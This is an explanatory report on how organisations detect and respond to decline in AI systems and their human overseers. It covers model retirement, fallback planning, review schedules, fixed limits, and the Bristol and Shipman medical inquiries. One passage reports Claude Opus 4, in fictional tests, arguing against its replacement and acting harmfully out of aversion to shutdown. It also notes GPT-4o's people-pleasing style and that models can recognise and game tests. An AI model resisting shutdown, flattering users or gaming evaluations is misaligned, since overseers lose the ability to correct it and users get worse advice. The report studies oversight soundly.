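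*Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that some users tried to build their own versions of GPT-4o before it was retired. Their attachment is evidence that the model gave them something they valued, but not that it was fit for every use. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes GPT-4o's style as people-pleasing. Users might prefer a model that agrees with them even when it gives worse advice, so popularity can make an unfit system harder to remove.

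Business, enterprise and education customers had seven more weeks, until 3 April, to adapt while they kept using GPT-4o in custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT they had set up for particular tasks. When a model retires, OpenAI automatically moves the GPTs that use it to the closest newer equivalent. This keeps them running, but a customer that does nothing will switch to a model it has never tested for that task. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes a gentler option that lets organisations whose work relies on an older model turn on access to selected older models for a limited period.

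Both removals of GPT-4o were product decisions, and OpenAI did not say that the model had degraded. The first removal failed because the replacement was worse at things some customers cared about. A company that had to withdraw a model for safety reasons could face the same objections and have less time to answer them.

### What Anthropic keeps of retired models

A model's retirement is easier to reverse if the developer keeps the weights. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. From 2025 on, the promise also covers models in significant use inside the company.

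Storing a model's weights costs little compared with serving the model to the public. Anthropic says it still has to retire models because the cost and complexity of serving them grow roughly in line with their number. Commercial interest can therefore lead a company to remove a sound model that few people use, or to keep a faulty one that sells well.

Keeping a model's weights may not be enough to restore a service. The model also needs compatible serving software and a suitable harness, and a customer's memory files may have changed since that model was removed. An organisation that wants to be able to return to an earlier model should also keep the old settings and a copy of the memory files.

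Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users of its website, and to others on request through the API. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* does not promise the same for other models. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger thezvi called the original commitments excellent first steps but said much more was needed to preserve access to old models.

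The company also interviews models before retirement and records any preferences they express, partly because it is uncertain whether models have interests that matter morally, and partly for safety. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against its own replacement, and when it had no other option, its aversion to shutdown led to harmful behaviour. Anthropic hopes that treating retiring models better will make such behaviour less likely, but it has not shown that the interviews have this effect. Operators should therefore prevent a system from blocking its own removal, for example by keeping its shutdown controls out of its reach.

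### Planning the fallback

An organisation can't safely remove a system if nothing else can do the work. *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning*, a textbook chapter on AI systems that process personal data, recommends planning for removal when the system is first designed. The organisation should list what feeds the system, what uses its output and who needs to know when it stops. Otherwise, a bank might turn off its fraud detector without turning off a connected program, which then sends customers false warnings.

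The fallback could be an earlier version, another supplier's model, simple rules or people. Replacing the hospital's letter-sorting system with clerks would take 25 hours of their time each day. If only one trained clerk were available for seven hours a day, 720 of the 1,000 daily letters would go unsorted, leaving a backlog of about 5,000 after a week. The hospital could train staff from other departments in advance and have them sort letters for a day every few months, which would also show whether they had kept the skill.

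People who oversee AI need substitutes too. Staffing an emergency stop around the clock takes 168 hours a week, slightly more than four people can cover at 40 hours each. With five trained people, the employer can suspend one and still cover every shift, but the other four would have to work 42 hours a week with no holidays or sick leave. An employer in that position will be reluctant to suspend anyone. Training two or three more people is expensive, but it lets the employer suspend someone who fails a test without overworking the others.

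For critical systems, the textbook chapter suggests running the old and new versions side by side for a short period, which can provide a paired test on real work. In the earlier calculation, detecting a two-point drop in accuracy took about 1,550 questions when 10% of results changed. The hospital would receive that many letters in under two days. Staff would need to check only the letters where the versions' results differ, which might be 155 or slightly more.

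Running two versions costs more and works only if the old version is still safe to use. After a dangerous failure, the operator may have to take the system offline immediately and accept slower service.

Privacy rules can make it harder to bring a removed system back. The textbook chapter advises organisations that retire a system to erase personal data they no longer need, including logs and backups, and warns that a model's weights may contain personal information. But investigators may need the logs to find out when a decline began, and a rollback requires the old model. The organisation should decide before removal what it must keep, who can see it and when to delete it.

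## How do the four mechanisms compare, and how should they be combined?

An organisation with a fallback can act on a warning, so it needs to know how soon each mechanism will give one and how often the warning will be wrong. Two simple models show what determines the delay in detection under scheduled review and the losses from a fixed limit. Both are illustrations with invented inputs, not estimates for any real system or workforce.

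### The delay of scheduled review

Suppose reviews take place at intervals of length T, and a decline is equally likely to begin at any moment between two of them. The next review is then T/2 away on average. If each review has a probability s of detecting the decline (its sensitivity), detection takes 1/s reviews on average, so the organisation waits another 1/s − 1 intervals after the first one. The expected delay is

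T/2 + T(1/s − 1) = T(1/s − 1/2)

The delay is 6 × (1.25 − 0.5) = 4.5 months for a six-monthly review with 80% sensitivity, and 12 × (2 − 0.5) = 18 months for a yearly review with 50% sensitivity. Holding the second review every six months would halve its delay to nine months, while keeping it yearly but raising its sensitivity to 100% would cut the delay to six months.

The formula assumes that misses are independent, so a fault missed at one review is just as likely to be caught at the next. This is reasonable when misses are due to luck, as when a reviewer happens to get easy seeded cases, but wrong when the test can't detect the fault at all. Suppose a test always catches 80% of faults and never catches the other 20%. At a single review, it looks the same as a test with an 80% chance of catching any fault. After three reviews, the test with independent misses has let through 0.2³, or 0.8%,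 of faults, while the other has still let through 20%. Those faults last until something else ends them, however often the organisation repeats the test. A legal test with an outdated answer key has this problem, and the remedy is a different test.

### The cost of a fixed limit

Now suppose that a fit system or person has a constant risk r per year of starting to decline, and that everyone leaves service after L years. The share still fit at the limit is e^(−rL). If nothing else catches the declines, the average time spent in service while degraded is

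L − (1 − e^(−rL))/r

With r = 0.1 and L = 5 years, about 61% of units are still fit when they have to leave. The other 39% spend an average of about 2.7 years in service while degraded, which makes the average across all units about 1.1 years.

A two-year limit would reduce degraded service from 21% of all service time to 9%, but 82% of those leaving would still be fit. The assumption of constant risk also makes limits look less useful, because if a reviewer who is fit after five years is no more likely to decline in the next year than a new one, replacing them gains nothing. Limits make more sense when the risk rises with age or use, or when reaching the limit only means a break or a restart.

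A limit is more useful as a backstop for faults that a test misses. If the yearly review's misses are independent, adding that review, with 50% sensitivity, to the five-year limit would cut average degraded service from about 13 months to 5.5. If the review always misses the same half of faults, the average is about 7.6 months. Without the limit, those missed faults would continue indefinitely.

### Heart surgery at Bristol

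We can compare the mechanisms using two British medical disasters. Public inquiries recorded what colleagues, complaints and routine checks did, and statisticians later worked out when a continuous test would have raised an alarm.

The Bristol Royal Infirmary performed open-heart surgery on children. According to the *Final Report* of the inquiry into the unit, the death rate among children under one was roughly double the rate elsewhere in England in five of the seven years from 1988 to 1994. Between 1991 and 1995, 30 to 35 more children under one died than expected at a typical unit. The inquiry found that the unit had failed to progress but had not necessarily got worse. It had still degraded in the sense used here, because other units had improved and it performed worse than the task by then required.

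Colleagues noticed the problems early. The BRI Inquiry's *The Expression of Concerns by Individuals and Reaction to Those Concerns* describes criticism from Wales in 1986 and the worries of Stephen Bolsin, an anaesthetist who joined the hospital in 1988. Bolsin wrote to the chief executive in 1990, who thought the letter was about the hospital's application for a new legal status. Several senior colleagues told Bolsin to keep records or check his figures. One set of figures he showed a clinical director in 1993 contained an error, which probably weakened his case.

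The unit's routine report for 1989/90 also gave an alarming death rate for children under one, 37.5% against 18.8% nationally, but nobody had a duty to act on it. The rate for 1990 was only 12.8%, and that one good year falsely reassured the clinicians. Outside the hospital, the government's advisory group thought the Royal College of Surgeons or the health authorities were monitoring quality, while the college thought the advisory group or the hospital was. When a parent raised concerns in 1992, one of the unit's own surgeons drafted the reply, which indicated that results were good.

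In *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003) applied a continuous test to the Bristol records. The test works like a cumulative-sum chart but adjusts for each patient's risk of death. With reasonable thresholds, it could have raised an alarm after publication of the 1991 Cardiac Surgical Register, a national record of results, but surgery did not formally stop until 1995.

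A rough calculation shows how quickly the evidence could build up. In 1991, 14 of 46 children under one died after open-heart surgery at Bristol, according to a timeline from the BRI Inquiry, while the national death rate for 1990 was 15.8%. On a chart designed to detect a doubled rate, each death adds 0.693 and each survival subtracts 0.208, so the year's total is

14 × 0.693 − 32 × 0.208 ≈ 3.0

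With an alarm threshold of 4, as in the earlier example, a second year like that would have been enough to trigger the alarm. This calculation doesn't adjust for how ill the children were, but the inquiry concluded that differences between patients could not explain Bristol's results.

The test would therefore have been slower than Bolsin, who had concerns within months of arriving. But the hospital could have agreed on the threshold in advance, which would have made an alarm harder to dismiss than one colleague's figures. In January 1995, nine clinicians, including the surgeon who was to operate, met to discuss whether an operation on an 18-month-old child should go ahead the next day. Although Bolsin dissented on other grounds, they agreed that there was no clinical reason to stop, and the child died.

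### Harold Shipman

Harold Shipman, a general practitioner (GP) near Manchester, murdered patients by injecting them with diamorphine, a strong painkiller. He hid what he did, whereas an overseer in decline may have nothing to hide and may not even know they are declining. Checks that failed to catch him might therefore work better on an honest person. But a large excess of deaths should appear in the records whatever its cause.

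The Shipman Inquiry's *The Police Investigation of March 1998* (2003) describes how a colleague's report failed. Linda Reynolds, a GP whose practice was opposite Shipman's, told the coroner that Shipman had signed cremation forms for 16 patients in three months. Her practice had three times as many patients and had lost 14. At that rate, Shipman would have lost about five. The detective who investigated did not understand why the comparison mattered, and nobody gave it to the health authority's medical adviser, who examined the patients' records. The adviser knew and respected Shipman, expected to find nothing wrong, and reassured the police. They closed the investigation within four weeks, and Shipman killed three more people before his arrest.

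Other colleagues had stayed silent, as physicians often do. The UK Government's *Learning from tragedy, keeping patients safe* (2007) mentions two who noticed that Shipman had used diamorphine for a condition it doesn't suit, but did not report it. According to the report, complaints were also a weak safeguard because patients deferred to doctors, and people saw little point in raising concerns with local health bodies that had little power over GPs.

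Routine checks did no better. The Shipman Inquiry found that Shipman killed at least 215 patients over 24 years, and that the systems for registering deaths, authorising cremations and investigating deaths neither deterred nor detected him. Those checks began with a certificate from the doctor who had treated the patient, so they were weakest when that doctor was the killer. Osborne and Osborne (2005), in *Regulating doctors*, argue that Shipman would have easily passed any appraisal of his fitness to practise. If they are right, yearly appraisals would have missed him every time, and the delay formula would not apply. A crudely forged will finally exposed him, and the inquiry's chair said it made detection inevitable, according to Dyer, in *Shipman murdered more than 200 patients, inquiry finds*.

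Spiegelhalter and colleagues calculated that their test could have raised an alarm about Shipman in 1985 or 1997, depending on the data and the doctors they compared him with. *Shipman's statistical legacy* (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004) uses the earlier date, 13 years before his arrest. His 65th known victim died the month after that date, so at least 150 of the confirmed victims died after the possible alarm.

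In practice, nobody had data on death rates for individual GPs. A pilot study for the inquiry could link the necessary records only from 1993 onwards. Evidence to the Thirlwall Inquiry, a later public inquiry into events at an English hospital, suggests that the pilot's method would have flagged Shipman about 18 months before anyone raised concerns. That warning would still have been useful, but it would have come about a decade after the theoretical date, because a continuous test can't detect anything until someone starts collecting the data.

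The pilot also shows how many false alarms to expect. Of 1,009 GPs, 12 crossed the alarm threshold between 1993 and 1999. Shipman was one, and the other 11 had many patients who died in care homes, which probably explains their results. At the same rate, monitoring all 27,000 GPs in England and Wales would have produced about 320 alarms over seven years, nearly all of them about innocent doctors. Spiegelhalter and Best therefore recommend the method as a screening tool, with a cautious investigation in stages after each alarm.

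Researchers chose Bristol and Shipman because they already knew that something had gone wrong, so these cases probably make continuous tests look better than they would in ordinary use. *Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system* tried a similar test on a less selective sample, 23,020 heart-bypass admissions in Massachusetts. Over 83 hospital-years, the test raised six alerts, while the state's public reports listed five cases of unusually high mortality. False alarms may therefore be manageable where each unit treats many patients and the records describe how ill they were.

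### The mechanisms side by side

The ratings in this table are judgements based on evidence from AI systems, medicine and airports, not measurements on a common scale. Independence means how free a check is from the influence of the person or system it assesses.

| Mechanism | Delay | False alarms | Main blind spot | Cost | Independence | Ease of manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled review of AI systems | Hours to months | Few, if the threshold allows for repeated tests | Faults outside the test; outdated answers | Cents for a change detector; high for expert marking | High, if the supplier doesn't write or mark the test | Easy if the supplier or model can recognise the test |
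| Scheduled review of overseers | Days to months with seeded cases; a year or more with examinations | Few with enough cases | New kinds of error; everyday inattention, in examinations | Low for quick approvals; high for slow work | High, if somebody outside the team runs it | Hard, unless cases look fake or questions leak |
| Complaints about AI systems | Weeks, in the Claude cases | Many, partly because users' standards rise | Errors users can't recognise | Low to collect; high to investigate | High, unless the team responsible judges them | Easy to inflate or dismiss |
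| Complaints about overseers | Often years | Many | Wrong approvals that nobody notices | Low | Depends on who investigates | Easy: a reviewer can approve everything |
| Peer review of AI systems | Minutes to days | Some, when judges favour similar models | Errors the judge shares | Low | Low for related models | Moderate: a developer can tune answers to suit the judge |
| Peer review of overseers | Months to years | Some, from rivalry or disagreement | Silence; habits the whole team shares | Low until someone contests it | Low within a team | Easy, through loyalty or grudges |
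| Fixed limit on AI systems | Up to the full term | Affects every sound system | Everything before the limit | Low for a restart; high for a new model | Complete | Hard, apart from exemptions |
| Fixed limit on overseers | Up to the full term | Affects every sound person | Everything before the limit | Low for a break; high for retirement | Complete | Hard, apart from exemptions |

Complaints and peer review are much worse at detecting degraded overseers than degraded AI systems, because one reviewer makes few mistakes and colleagues often keep quiet about them. An employer of overseers therefore relies more on seeded cases than the supplier of a widely used AI system relies on any single test.

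### When a system and its overseer decline together

An overseer who loses skill also stops noticing that the system is failing. Suppose an overseer checks 10,000 outputs each month and blocks every error they notice.

| | At approval | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the system makes | 100 | 200 |
| Share the overseer catches | 80% | 40% |
| Errors caught | 80 | 80 |
| Errors that get through | 20 | 120 |

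The system makes twice as many errors and the overseer catches half the share it did before, so six times as many get through. But the overseer still reports 80 errors a month, so a manager who tracks that number would conclude that nothing had changed.

The overseer and the system could easily decline in sequence. A year of good results can leave the overseer complacent and out of practice, and so less able to notice if the system then gets worse. The overseer's decisions may also be used as the correct answers for monitoring or retraining the system. In that case, each error the overseer misses is recorded as a correct answer, and a cumulative-sum chart built on those records would stay flat.

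The employer can find out what happened by measuring the overseer separately. If the overseer now catches 40% of seeded errors, then 80 reported errors imply about 80 / 0.40 = 200 real ones. This works only if the seeded errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones. Alternatively, somebody else can recheck a random sample of the outputs the overseer approved. They should find about one error in a sample of 500 taken at approval, and about six in a sample of the same size taken a year later.

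The argument for joint decline is based on how the two depend on each other. How often and how fast it happens is uncertain. The precaution is still worth taking because it adds little work, since the employer needs seeded cases for other reasons.

### Which checks fail together

Two checks are much better than one only if they miss different faults. If their misses are independent, their combined sensitivity is

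s = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)

Adding a second check with 50% sensitivity to the yearly review would raise the combined sensitivity to 75% and cut the expected delay from 18 months to 10, provided the two checks miss faults independently. If the second check misses exactly the same faults as the first, the delay stays at 18 months. A weaker check with independent misses would be more useful than that, since even 30% sensitivity would cut the delay to about 12.5 months.

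| Combination | Likely to fail together? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system and a judge from the same model family | Yes | They tend to accept the same wrong answers |
| Two reviewers on one team | Yes | The same run of good results can make both complacent |
| Users' approvals and users' complaints | Yes | Both depend on the same person noticing the error |
| Two tests with the same answer key | Yes | An outdated answer misleads both |
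| A fixed test and complaints | Mostly no | Complaints reveal unexpected failures; the test finds errors users can't recognise |
| A paired test of the system and seeded cases for the overseer | No, if different people write the answers | Each has its own known answers |
| Any test and an expiry date | No | The date doesn't depend on detecting anything |

An expiry date still fails if the replacement inherits the fault. A new session that starts from a wrong summary is no better than the old one, and a new reviewer trained by a complacent team may learn the same habits.

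The organisation also has to decide what to do when two checks disagree. Suppose each has a sensitivity of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, and their errors are independent. Acting when either raises an alarm gives a sensitivity of 75% and a false-alarm rate of almost 10%. Acting only when both raise an alarm lowers these to 25% and 0.25%. One alarm is therefore enough for a reversible restriction, but not for a dismissal.

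An operator of AI systems can reduce costs by using cheap, continuous checks to decide when to run expensive ones. *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation* (Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues, 2012) makes a similar separation between three tasks: rating organisations, screening them to decide which to inspect, and monitoring them continuously. For AI systems, a jump in complaints about one version could trigger a paired test, as could an alarm from a change detector. Regular tests and approvals that expire would limit how long any fault these checks miss could last.

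Seeded cases would check overseers continuously. Limits on working hours would deal with fatigue, and a periodic shutdown exercise would test what seeded cases can't. If an overseer's score falls, colleagues may be able to explain why.

All of this can still fail as it did at Bristol, where several people had worrying figures and each outside body thought another was responsible. One named person should receive the results of every check and have the authority to suspend a system or an overseer. That person should not manage the overseer or work for the system's supplier. They also need a deputy, because their judgement can decline too.
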